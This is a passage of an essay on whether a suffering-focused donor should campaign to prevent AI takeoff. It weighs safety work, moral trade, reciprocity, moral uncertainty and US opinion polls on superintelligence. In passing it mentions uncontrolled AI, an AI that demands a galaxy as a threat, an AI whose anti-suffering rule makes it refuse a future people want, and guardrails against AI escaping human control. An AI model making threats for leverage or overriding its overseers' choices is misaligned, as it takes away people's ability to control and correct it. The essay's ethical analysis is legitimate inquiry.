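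One reason for optimism is that few people have tried. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide to s-risks, citing a 2016 paper by Althaus and Gloor, argues that the best opportunities in a neglected field are less likely to be already taken. But the guide also points out that people with other aims sometimes do the same work. This is a problem for premise 3, because if a safeguard appeals to everyone, alignment researchers may develop it without the donor's help, and her money will add less.

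In the running example, takeoff futures contribute −12 to the downside-focused person's total, so cutting the suffering in them by 1% would gain her 0.12. Aligned futures account for −4 of the −12 and uncontrolled ones for −8. A safeguard that works only after control has failed would have to remove 1.5% of the suffering in uncontrolled futures to gain her as much.

This might be feasible if a few rare disasters account for most of the suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks they probably do, just as a few very large wars account for most deaths in war. Suppose one uncontrolled future in 200 scored −2,000 and the others scored about −10, which keeps the average at −20. Turning 3% of the rare disasters into ordinary failures would then gain her the 0.12.

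If her safety work had only a one in ten chance of achieving this, its expected value would be 0.012. The campaign would then be better by her values if it had more than about a 9% chance of lowering *p* by one point. The history of bans on other technologies gives her little reason to be confident that its chance is that high, so premise 3 compares two plans that might both achieve nothing.

### Whether other people would accept it

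Gloor calls fail-safe measures positive or at worst "unobjectionable" under virtually all other value systems. Sotala and Gloor describe preventing s-risks as a common interest of many value systems. People can disagree about what makes a future good and still agree that it should not contain torture.

That is true of safeguards that act only when control has failed, but less true of some others. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers giving an AI a rule never to cause suffering, and points out that if the AI's other goals had no upper limit, the rule would have to be infinitely strong to work reliably. An AI with such a rule would refuse to create the future in which 99% of people live very well and 1% suffer greatly. The upside-focused person would think this refusal a terrible waste. Each point off the score of an aligned future is a loss of 0.4 for her, so a safeguard that made aligned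 futures just 1.2% worse would be as bad for her as lowering *p* by one percentage point.

The two camps may also find it harder to agree when time is short. The writer who gave the rule about extinction expected the best research for reaching a utopia to overlap a lot with the best research for avoiding a dystopia. For example, both camps would want AI systems that people can correct. But he thought the overlap might shrink if researchers believed powerful AI was close and had to choose what to do first.

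Premise 3 requires the acceptable methods to work "nearly as well" as prevention. How close they must come depends on how much weight the donor gives to other people's values. The two people's units can't simply be added, but they can be roughly compared by expressing each gain or loss as a share of the range between that person's best and worst futures. This range is 100 points for the upside-focused person and 19 for the downside-focused one. If *p* falls by one percentage point, the upside-focused person loses 0.49% of her range and the downside-focused person gains 0.74% of hers. On this measure, even a donor who gave both views equal weight should choose prevention over doing nothing.

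She should not choose the campaign over safety work worth 0.12, which gains 0.63% and makes nobody worse off. The safety work would need to gain her only about 0.05, a third as much as the campaign, to be the better choice. Other ways of comparing the two views would give other thresholds. But on this one, an appeal to other people's hopes is not enough to rule out prevention, and the objection succeeds only if she has an alternative that works at least moderately well.

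### A trade between the two views

The people who hope for a very good future could also offer the donor something in return for giving up her campaign. This would be a moral trade, an exchange between people with different values that leaves each better off by their own values.

Suppose the upside-focused person moves some researchers from alignment to worst-case safety, where their work is worth another 0.03 to the downside-focused person. If the researchers had stayed in alignment, they would have raised *a* by 0.001. That would have been worth 0.08 to the upside-focused person and 0.008 to the downside-focused person, who also prefers aligned AI on her original scores.

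| | Downside-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign lowers *p* by one percentage point | +0.14 | −0.49 |
| Safety work cuts suffering in takeoff futures by 1% | +0.12 | 0 |
| The same safety work, plus the redirected researchers | +0.142 | −0.08 |

Both people do better under the trade than under the campaign, but the downside-focused person does only slightly better. She should go back to the campaign if her own work cut suffering by 0.9% instead of 1%, which would leave her with 0.13, or if the redirected researchers achieved only 0.025.

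The upside-focused person could then offer more. She would be better off giving up anything less than 0.49 than facing the campaign, and 0.49 is about six times what she is giving up now. If each extra researcher achieved as much as the last, six times the effort would be worth about 0.135 to the downside-focused person. That would make some deal possible even if the donor's own safety work achieved almost nothing. In practice, later researchers would probably achieve less because the earlier ones would have taken the best projects.

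If the downside-focused person scored both kinds of takeoff ten times as badly, at −100 and −200, the campaign would be worth 1.49 to her and the trade 1.42. She would then want about a third more redirected effort, which the upside-focused person could provide while still clearly benefiting from the trade. But the upside-focused person should refuse the original trade if she thought the chance of alignment was below 9%, because she would then lose less from the campaign than the 0.08 she gives up in the trade.

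The trade also makes sense only if the donor would otherwise run the campaign and it would have a real chance of succeeding. If she planned it only so that someone would pay her to drop it, she would be making a threat, much like the AI that demanded a galaxy. An outsider might not be able to tell whether she had planned it for that reason.

Finally, nobody can sign an agreement on behalf of everyone who shares their values, so other suffering reducers could start the same campaign after the researchers had moved. The donor could check that the researchers had changed jobs, but she would find it harder to tell whether their new work was any good.

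### Which ways of slowing AI the objection rules out

The objection applies most strongly to prevention, because prevention helps the downside-focused person by stopping the futures that other people hope for. Those people lose more as prevention becomes more successful.

Someone who hopes for galaxies full of happy beings would lose almost nothing from a ten-year delay, but a 75-year-old with heart disease could die before she could be cured. The donor would therefore need to show people like her that the delay would reduce their risk of dying in a takeoff.

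A conditional pause could serve the hopes that prevention would destroy. Suppose a pause would raise *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 but had a 10% chance of never ending. The upside-focused total would rise by about 3.3 and the downside-focused total by about 1.8, so both people should support it. They would still disagree about its terms, because clearer conditions for ending the pause, which cut the chance of permanence to 2%, would raise the upside-focused total by another 3.8 and lower the downside-focused total by 0.8. The donor could join the campaign in good faith if she accepted those conditions. She would be acting uncooperatively if she told her allies that she wanted a temporary pause while working to make the conditions for ending it impossible to meet.

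She might still have better uses for her money. If Vinding is right that other work would do more good than campaigning for a pause, she could fund worst-case safety and leave the campaign to others. The people who want a pause would then have no reason to complain that she had harmed them.

Steering usually passes the test, but that depends on what the AI is steered toward. Making an uncontrolled AI less likely to create suffering doesn't take away anything the upside-focused person wants. Designing an AI never to leave Earth would rule out nearly everything she hopes for, even if takeoff went ahead, so she might well see little difference between that and a ban.

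### The victims who cannot bargain

All of these bargains are between people who are alive now, and the minds that might suffer in a colonised galaxy are not represented in them. If the donor gives up a campaign worth 0.14 for safety work worth 0.12, she may think she is being generous to people with other values, but those future minds bear the loss.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide describes a moral view that supports this complaint. On this view, we have a responsibility to avoid foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes for other beings unless those same beings also receive benefits that make up for it. In the future where 99% of people live very well, their happiness doesn't benefit the 1% who suffer. Someone who holds this view could accept that the upside-focused person's hopes are sincere but deny that they justify the risk.

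Campaigners for animals face a similar problem. Suppose a campaigner agrees to stop calling for a ban on hen cages if egg producers use larger ones. The hens have no say in this. But if the ban had little chance of becoming law, the agreement may be the best anyone could do for them, and refusing it on principle would leave them in the smaller cages.

For the same reason, the complaint is strongest against a donor who gives up an effective campaign and gets nothing in return. It is weaker against the trade, which gains 0.142, compared with 0.14 for the campaign. A lawyer appointed to represent the victims should accept the trade if she trusts those figures. But she would have good reason not to rely on them, since the difference is tiny and the figure for safety work is much less certain than it looks. She might insist on more redirected researchers, and on seeing results before the campaign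 ended.

Her clients might not all want the same thing, either, since a ban would abandon any animals that an aligned AI would have rescued.

An upside-focused person could add that the happy inhabitants of a colonised galaxy have no say in the decision either. If every possible inhabitant of the 99% happy future could vote on whether to bring it about, the happy ones would presumably win by 99 to 1. A suffering reducer could answer that no majority is entitled to vote for someone else's torture. She could also say that people who never exist lose nothing, whereas creating a mind to suffer wrongs that mind. The upside-focused person would reply that a future without those happy lives is much worse, even if nobody is there to miss them. Giving future minds a say would therefore not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which of them should have one.

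## Reasons to give weight to values one does not share

The donor can accept that other people sincerely hope for galaxies full of happy beings and still ask why she should give weight to a hope she doesn't share. If she chooses safety work worth 0.12 over a campaign worth 0.14, she accepts a little more suffering for their sake. According to premise 4 of the objection, she has reason to do this. Some proposed reasons apply only while the other side offers something in return, while others would apply even if nobody ever found out what she did.

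### Trading with people who disagree

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes a trade between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that he will give up meat and she will give 1% of her income to the poor. Both think the trade makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

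People who want opposite things can still trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a group that opposes gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a group that supports it. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send the money to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Each would then see the two gifts together as equivalent to a $500 gift to their own side, so the deal is good for both if each thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign. A donor who wants to prevent takeoff could make the same deal with someone who pays lobbyists to speed it up, and they could spend the money on worst-case safety.

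In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a contest for control of the whole future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild nature as it is, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in it. Each side has a 50% chance of building the first very powerful AI and getting everything it wants. Each scores winning at 100 and losing at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side. Under a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as many insects. Each side might then get 60 for certain.

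Each side's share depends on its power. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. One standard solution, the Nash bargain, is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. On Tomasik's figures, it gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Tomasik admitted that this amounts to "might makes right" but saw no way to avoid it. The donor has little power, since her campaign would probably fail, so she should not expect people to offer much in return for her restraint.

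Takeoff is also harder to divide than a population of wild animals, because it either happens or doesn't. For one-off choices like this, Ord suggests drawing lots, or letting one side have its way and compensating the other. In the case he works through, compensation is usually better for both sides. Tomasik had a similar arrangement in mind when he said he was willing to let others pursue space colonisation and hoped they would maintain safeguards against suffering in return.

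Ord thinks the main obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust. Paul has to trust that Victoria is making her donations, which he could check from her receipts. He also has to trust that she wouldn't have made them anyway, which receipts can't prove. Ord thinks this second kind of trust is easiest to establish in deals that last a year or so between people who know each other well. A deal over takeoff might have to last for decades and involve thousands of strangers.

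It would also involve many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Ord points out that if nobody could enforce a deal and there were no reputation to lose, most forms of consequentialism would forbid a person to keep her side of the deal once the other party had kept theirs. An upside-focused consequentialist might promise safeguards in return for the donor's restraint, then drop them after takeoff, when the donor could no longer do anything about it.

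Moral trade can also reward people for inventing threats. Ord's example is a man who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat, hoping someone will pay him to stop. If a foundation offered to fund worst-case safety whenever someone abandoned a campaign against AI, many people would soon announce campaigns just to get that work funded. Ord replies that people would stop making offers if the offers did more harm than good. They probably would, but then honest campaigners would lose the chance to trade too.

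Some trades are between people who want the same thing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers things that many people want for moral reasons, but not enough to pay for alone. Suppose a hundred people each value a dollar spent on preventing suffering as much as three cents spent on themselves. None of them would give the dollar alone. But if they all agree to give a dollar, a hundred dollars goes to preventing suffering, which is worth three dollars to each of them. The donor could try to arrange deals like this with upside-focused people, most of whom also dislike suffering.

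The chance of a trade gives her a reason to propose one before she starts her campaign, but not to hold back if nobody accepts.

### Reciprocity and reputation

Tomasik gave a broader rule in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). He argued that people should help those with other values when they can do a lot of good with little sacrifice, and should give up small benefits to avoid seriously harming them, but should stop if the others work against them. He recommended this even to readers who care nothing for the other side's values.

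The rule fits the choice between the campaign and the safety work well, because the donor would give up 0.02 to spare the upside-focused person a loss of 0.49. The rule has less force if the donor has no good alternative, because she would then give up the whole 0.14, which is not a small sacrifice.

Tomasik's example is a fair at which supporters of two rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, each have a stall. Each group thinks the other's program is harmful. A group can help to organise the fair, which brings visitors to both stalls, or spend all its time on its own. One group's results, counting the other's success as a partial loss, are:

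| | The other group helps | The other group works on its own stall |
|---|---|---|
| Help to organise | 10 | −2.5 |
| Work on own stall | 20 | 7.5 |

The groups face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by working on its own stall, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both helped. If the fair may be held again, a group that lets the other down this year could lose the other's help in future. If each group would never help again after one betrayal, each does better by helping as long as there is always at least an 80% chance of another fair.

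There may be no second takeoff. Tomasik described the race to control the first very powerful AI as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but pointed out that the parties would meet many times before it was decided. The donor would deal for years with the same researchers, officials and funders, who could return her favours or her hostility. But as takeoff approached, each meeting would be more likely to be the last. In the example, cooperation is no longer worthwhile once the chance of another round falls below 80%, so reciprocity may fail just when the most important decisions have to be made.

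If she gained a reputation for being uncooperative, people outside the dispute might also stop helping her. If her campaign had a 10% chance of lowering *p* by one percentage point, it would be worth 0.014 to her. Suppose AI laboratories refused to work with suffering-focused researchers in response, and this prevented an eighth of the safety work, which is worth 0.12 in total. She would then lose 0.015, slightly more than her expected gain. Much of the damage would fall on other suffering reducers who had no part in the campaign.

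She might try to avoid this by campaigning in secret. Tomasik thought the risk of exposure was too great and recommended actually becoming someone who wants to help people with other values. He admitted there might be "a little bit of faith" in this advice.

An open campaign might do her reputation little harm, since people routinely lobby against one another's hopes and rarely call it a betrayal. Now that the heads of leading laboratories favour slower development, hardly anyone would think worse of her for supporting a delay, though people might if she announced that she wanted nobody ever to colonise space. Concern for her reputation is therefore a reason to be careful about prevention, but hardly a reason to stay out of the debate over a pause.

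### Who is acting alone

Friends who call the donor uncooperative may also have in mind the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects all the others. Even if every member wants what is best for everyone, the group will take the step too often if each relies on her own judgement, because it takes only one person who overestimates the benefits. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner is the bidder who valued the item most and so may have paid too much.

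Suppose ten laboratories can each launch an AI that is too dangerous to launch. Each tests it independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one laboratory launches it is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. If six of the ten had to agree before anyone could launch it, the chance would be about 0.015%. Real laboratories use similar tests and would often make the same mistakes, which makes a vote less useful. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 10% under either rule.

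Unlike a laboratory that decides to launch AI, the donor cannot act alone to stop it. To get a ban, she would have to persuade a legislature and then many governments, which is closer to needing six votes out of ten. The unilateralist's curse is therefore mainly an argument against letting each developer decide when to launch.

It could still apply to people who want to stop AI. A saboteur who destroyed a crucial chip factory would be acting alone in this sense. A treaty could have a similar fault if every member had to agree before development resumed, because the most pessimistic government could decide for everyone. If the AI were safe and each of ten governments had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one would block it about 65% of the time.

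The curse also assumes that people share aims and disagree only because some of them have misjudged the situation. The donor could agree with her friends about every probability and still want to prevent takeoff because she gives suffering more weight. In that case, being in the minority doesn't show that she is wrong about the facts.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support a general rule of going along with the group, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Many good ideas began with a few people who almost everyone thought were wrong. Tomasik wanted people to keep arguing for unpopular ideas, but to defer to others where one person's action could undo everyone else's restraint. By that standard, the donor can publish the case for prevention but should not sabotage anything.

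### Doubt about one's own values

The donor may also doubt that suffering deserves so much priority. Tomasik points out that with different genes and a different upbringing she would have had other people's values, and that she may still come to share them. If she thinks this is a real possibility, she has reason to prefer projects that are good by both her current values and theirs.

It is hard to say how much weight each view should get. Suppose she is 60% confident in the downside-focused view and 40% confident in the upside-focused one. She could multiply each view's score for the campaign by her confidence in that view and add the results, which gives 0.6 × 0.14 − 0.4 × 0.49, or about −0.11. But the two scores are in different units, so the sum means little. The suffering-focused writer who gave the rule about extinction in 2018 rejected this kind of sum because it predictably favours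 upside-focused views.

He gave more weight to an imagined moral parliament. The donor pictures 100 delegates, 60 for the downside-focused view and 40 for the upside-focused one, who bargain over what she should do. If a simple majority decided everything, the 40 would never get their way, so the delegates are supposed to trade support, with each group conceding what matters less to it to get what matters more. In this case, the 60 slightly prefer the campaign to the safety work, while the 40 strongly oppose the campaign. The 60 should therefore agree to the safety work in return for support on some later decision.

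She can get a rough threshold by comparing each gain or loss with the range between a view's best and worst futures. On this measure, she should choose the campaign over the safety work only if she is more than about 82% confident in the downside-focused view. If her only alternative is to do nothing, 40% confidence is enough.

Moral uncertainty therefore does not protect other people's hopes from someone who is 95% sure of her values. It can also give weight to repellent views. If the donor thought she might one day believe that sinners deserve endless punishment, that belief would get a few delegates too. Tomasik treated moral uncertainty as an extra reason to cooperate and thought the other reasons were strong enough without it.

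### Cooperation with similar reasoners elsewhere

Suppose the two groups at the fair will never meet again and cannot communicate, but each knows that the other thinks exactly as it does. Both will make the same decision, so each can expect 10 if they help and 7.5 if they don't. Douglas Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason "superrationality".

Whether helping is rational depends on which decision theory is right. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, so each group should work on its own stall, because neither can affect what the other does. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome given everything the choice is evidence for, including things it does not cause. If *q* is the probability that the other group makes the same choice, a group that helps should expect 12.5*q* − 2.5, and one that works on its own stall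 should expect 20 − 12.5*q*. Helping is better if *q* is above 90%.

Few people are that alike. Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote the superrationality section of the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay, doubts that the idea has strong implications for how people should treat each other on Earth. But he thinks the multiverse, if there is one, probably contains many beings who think about decisions exactly as he does but have different values. Some of them may care what happens here. If he takes their values into account, that is evidence that they take his into account in their own parts of the multiverse.

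On this reasoning, the donor might give up her campaign because some of these distant beings want happy galaxies. She could then expect those who control galaxies of their own to do more to prevent suffering there. Unlike reciprocity, this argument would apply even to a one-time, secret decision.

It also works only if there are enough such beings, they care about events here, and evidential decision theory, or another theory that gives similar weight to these correlations, is right. The donor would need some idea of what these beings want. If most of them feared suffering more than they hoped for happiness, the same argument would favour prevention. Supporters of the idea mostly recommend ordinary cooperation and moral reflection, and hope that wiser descendants will work out the rest. This advice is sensible, but for now it adds little to the donor's other reasons.

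### Respect for what other people want from life

These reasons all appeal to aims the donor has or might come to have. She might also think that other people's plans deserve respect whether or not respecting them helps her. The writer with the rule about extinction divides morality into care, an unconditional concern for others that may put suffering first, and cooperation, which includes respecting what other people want to do with their lives. Someone who gives weight to both could work mainly against suffering and still refuse to make human extinction more likely.

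Respect can bind the donor even in a one-time choice that no one else will ever discover. But some hopes deserve more respect than others. An engineer who has spent thirty years designing spacecraft has a stronger claim than someone who merely likes the idea of happy galaxies, because she has built her life around a goal that prevention would frustrate.

Respect for people's life goals also limits what developers may do. If a couple's life goal is to see their children grow up, a takeoff that kills everyone would prevent that.

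The same writer proposes that people should favour projects that are good according to other value systems and count it against a project if it is bad according to them. Under this rule, the weight given to each value system depends on how prominently people endorse it and whether potential allies hold it.

One objection is that this rule favours the powerful. In a slave society, slaveholders' values would be prominent and slaveholders would make useful allies, while the slaves' values would count for little. Tomasik suggested considering future as well as present influence. He expected concern for animals to grow dramatically, so he warned against settling too early for small concessions. Considering future influence helps groups that will gain it, but the rule still gives no weight to the values of people who will never have any influence.

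The rule seems to combine two reasons that should stay separate. If the donor wants help with her own goals, she should pay most attention to the people who can give it. But if her reason is respect, a farm worker's plans matter as much as a senator's. She should then consider how many people hope for a future that needs aligned AI and how much of their lives they have built around it, but not how much money or influence they have.

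### When the other side doesn't cooperate

Tomasik proposed a bargain in which suffering reducers would accept other people's wish to colonise space, provided that those people worked harder to reduce the suffering it would involve instead of trying to make it more likely. An upside-focused funder who lobbied for a faster takeoff and spent nothing on preventing suffering would be breaking this bargain.

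The Center on Long-Term Risk essay advises people in this position to stop being nice until the others start to cooperate. Tomasik gives Barack Obama as a cautionary example, saying he repeatedly made concessions to Republicans and got nothing in return. In this position, the donor would have less reason to hold back for the sake of trade or reciprocity. Her doubts about her own values would remain, and so would any duty to respect other people's plans, though she might owe less to people who did not respect hers.

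She would also have to be careful about whom she held responsible. A laboratory that ignores the risk of suffering does not represent everyone who hopes for its technology. A 75-year-old waiting for a heart treatment has broken no agreement, and a ban would harm her as well as the laboratory.

Prevention is also a poor way to answer someone who won't cooperate. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, successful strategies never defected first, and they answered defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation. This gives the other side a reason to start cooperating, because the punishment then stops. If a ban on AI really were permanent, it would continue however well the other side behaved. A conditional pause could work as Axelrod's strategies did if its conditions included safeguards against suffering, because developers could end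 it by adopting them.

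## Whether people hold hopes that require aligned AI

The donor has little reason to hold back for the sake of other people's hopes unless many people have them. Writers on space colonisation often have such hopes, but they are unusual. To find out whose hopes her campaign would threaten, she has to ask whether people want a radically longer or better life, whether they think it requires AI beyond human level, whether they would mind if such AI never came, and whether they would accept its risks.

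### Hopes for a much longer or happier life

The suffering-focused writer who gave the rule about extinction noted that many people don't list living for an extremely long time, or being happier than present technology allows, as priorities when they describe their goals. But he also suggested that people may leave these things out because they don't believe they are possible, and that the longing for heaven may show that people want them.

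Someone who longs for heaven wants endless happiness, but if she expects to reach it after she dies, a ban on AI would not deprive her of it. She may also think a technological version a poor substitute.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) provides some more direct evidence. It reports an online survey of 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and then judged whether various benefits were good reasons to develop it. Of the respondents, 58% said "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason and 22% said it was a bad one. Space exploration and colonisation was a good reason for 56%, and expanding human capabilities and consciousness was for 53%.

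These figures probably overstate how many people hope for such things, since respondents could approve of every benefit without giving anything up. The survey also combined disease, ageing and death, so someone who wanted only an end to cancer had to judge immortality too. Of the same respondents, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that was only as good as human experts. Fear of superhuman AI may explain some of the 25-point difference, but the gap also suggests that a fair number of people want cures without wanting to live forever.

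Other polls suggest that people's hopes for AI are modest. Weimer (2026) reports in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* that a majority of Americans agree that AI will alleviate suffering. When a poll of 1,604 adults asked how AI would affect their own lives, the most common answer, at 28%, was "somewhat" positively, so few of them were probably expecting utopia.

A future with 10<sup>25</sup> happy minds around each star would also require those minds to run on computers, which many people seem to oppose. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey in which 66% of a representative sample of Americans supported a ban on developing AI that can feel. In a 2023 wave of the same series, 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. Some respondents may have pictured miserable or dangerous machines, and might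 feel differently about happy ones. But a ban on sentient AI would rule out most of what the upside-focused person hopes for.

### Whether these hopes need AI beyond human level

Bryson Gillette's respondents found the benefits of expert-level AI most appealing. 83% saw curing diseases as a good reason to develop it, and 75% saw better access to education and healthcare as one. No benefit of superhuman AI got more than 67%. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed the statement against superintelligence, said in the Future of Life Institute's announcement that people could get the most from AI without superintelligence. Aguirre's proposal for Tool AI rests on a similar hope.

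It may be hard to stop at expert level, though. The survey described a system that could carry out original research from start to finish without human guidance. If it could do AI research, it could help build its successor, which is how a takeoff might begin. Few respondents expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI. A ban on takeoff could leave them most of the benefits they want if they are right, but if they are wrong, it might also have to cover the systems they expect to cure diseases, in which case they would lose more than they realise.

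People may not want AI to work alone, even if it performs at an expert level. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate.

### Whether people would mind if it never came

News reports of the Bryson Gillette survey often gave a single figure, such as Fortune's (2025) report that 64% of adults thought superintelligence should not be developed until it was provably safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* split that figure into the 30% of adults who thought superhuman AI should never be developed and the 34% who thought it should be developed only once people had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The donor can count on only the 30% to welcome prevention.

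We can't tell from the survey how many of the 34% would be sorry if superhuman AI never arrived, because people can be willing to allow something under strict conditions without hoping for it. Another 16% of adults were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business or as quickly as possible, and would presumably be sorry. A further 16% had mixed views. The share who would be sorry could therefore be anywhere from about 16% to about 66%.

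A few people would very much mind a future without general AI. H.F. asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why people could not simply accept a future in which humanity continued for more than ten thousand years without general AI, with each person living about a century. Most of the effective altruists H.F. had talked to thought such a future was undesirable, or at least not the best available.

The wider public is uneasy about AI but does not reject it outright. *Public Attitudes on AI* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) found that 59.4% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to cross boundaries that should not be crossed. Yet more Americans expected AI to make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%). Someone who holds both views could support strict limits on AI without wanting them to be permanent.

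### Whether people would accept the risk

In the Bryson Gillette survey, 66% said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. At least 24% must therefore have accepted both that reason and an end to disease, ageing and death as a good reason to develop it. Respondents did not have to choose between the two.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely American voters about risk more directly in June 2026. They agreed, by 82% to 8%, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. This is far more cautious than the calculation that a person with 40 years left should accept a risk of death above 90% for a chance of living a thousand. But the question did not offer a thousand years of life or state how large the risk was, so it cannot show how much risk people would accept.

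Older voters are the most worried about AI. Of those aged 65 and over, 73% were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should generally want an earlier launch, because they have the least time to wait. They may not believe the cures are coming, or they may care more about their grandchildren's safety. They may also not want to live for centuries, in which case they would lose less from a delay than the life-expectancy figures imply. None of these explanations makes a delay less harmful to a 75-year-old who is desperate for a heart treatment.

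Some of the caution reflects distrust of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a Pew Research poll in which 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Someone could share the upside-focused person's hopes but refuse to accept the risk from today's developers, and she might accept it from an international scientific body.

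### How much the wording matters

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved it safe, easily beat no regulation but lost badly to mandatory safety standards.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Build no smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
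| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Bryson Gillette | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% support |
| Bryson Gillette | How superhuman AI should be developed | 30% say never |

The 82% and the 21% can both be accurate. A ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would cover many systems that are not smarter than humans. The mandatory standards also came with a promise of guardrails to stop AI from escaping human control. Voters who chose them may have assumed that engineers already know how to build such guardrails. If nobody does, strictly enforcing the standards would halt the most powerful systems until somebody found out how.

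Journalists can also blur the difference between delay and prevention. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* says one poll question was about whether regulation should aim to delay superintelligence, then reports that 63% wanted regulation to "actively prevent" it. Supporters of a ten-year delay and supporters of a permanent ban could both cite that article.

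Figures on support for delay alone are easier to interpret. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down. In the 2023 wave of the survey that asked about uploading minds, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

The results also depend on the sample. When Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, 57% supported banning sentient AI instead of 66%. Prolific users had more experience with AI, but the differences the researchers measured did not explain most of the gap in attitudes. The AI Policy Institute also recruited from online panels that people choose to join.

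Several of these figures come from organisations that campaign on AI, and all are from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. A ban would also affect the hopes of people elsewhere. People in a country with few doctors might be keener on medical AI, or they might expect richer countries to keep the benefits.

### What the Statement on Superintelligence asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* had 71,390 signatures by July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. It calls for a prohibition on AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks, "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus and public support.

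This is a conditional pause, because the signatories name conditions under which it could end. The blogger thezvi reads it much the same way in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. But the words "not lifted before" do not require anyone to lift the prohibition once both conditions hold, so someone who wants a permanent prohibition can sign in good faith.

The Bryson Gillette figures give a rough idea of whether the public could ever be satisfied. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and the 34% who were waiting for confirmation accepted this, they and the 16% who are already content would make up half of all adults. The 16% with mixed views could bring the total to about two-thirds. It is unclear whether that counts as strong support, because the statement gives no figure.

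The statement is also compatible with less ambitious hopes. Its introduction says that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", and the prohibition does not cover these tools. A person who wants better cancer treatment could lose little by signing if tools well short of superintelligence can deliver it.

The Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who wanted development to go as fast as possible. The remainder includes about 11% who were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business, as well as people with mixed views. A more careful claim would be that 64% oppose building it under present conditions.

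### When building AI is the uncooperative act

The objection from cooperation could also apply to AI companies. Many people hope that humans will remain in charge, and superintelligence could prevent that. A developer might be able to cure many diseases with more limited AI that most people would accept. He also has as much reason as the donor to respect values he doesn't share. If these claims are true, he should build the more limited AI instead of superintelligence.

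His project may also harm people more directly than her campaign. It could kill people who never wanted it if it fails, whereas her success would let people keep the lives they have now, though some would die of diseases that AI would have cured. Even if a rival will build superintelligence anyway, that does not show that other people accept the risk. It gives him a reason to seek a joint halt, and at most an excuse for continuing until he gets one.

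He might have a better defence if limited AI could not do nearly as much good. Someone who wants to live for a thousand years may need superintelligence to make that possible, or at least to make it possible before he dies. But he would then be asking everyone to take a risk for a benefit that 22% of respondents consider a bad reason to build superintelligence.

The same poll gives the donor no mandate for prevention. Suppose that people who never want superhuman AI would rather wait for proof of safety than build it now, and that people content to build it now would rather wait than never have it. In a vote that left out everyone with mixed or no views, waiting would beat building now by 64% to 16% and never building by 50% to 30%. A conditional pause would therefore be easier to defend to the public than her campaign or his project, though mandatory standards might beat all three.

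If her friends count people's hopes for AI against her campaign, they should also count people's fears about AI against the laboratories. An upside-focused person who calls prevention uncooperative but sees nothing wrong with an immediate takeoff is giving weight only to the values she shares.

### Strong hopes and weak preferences

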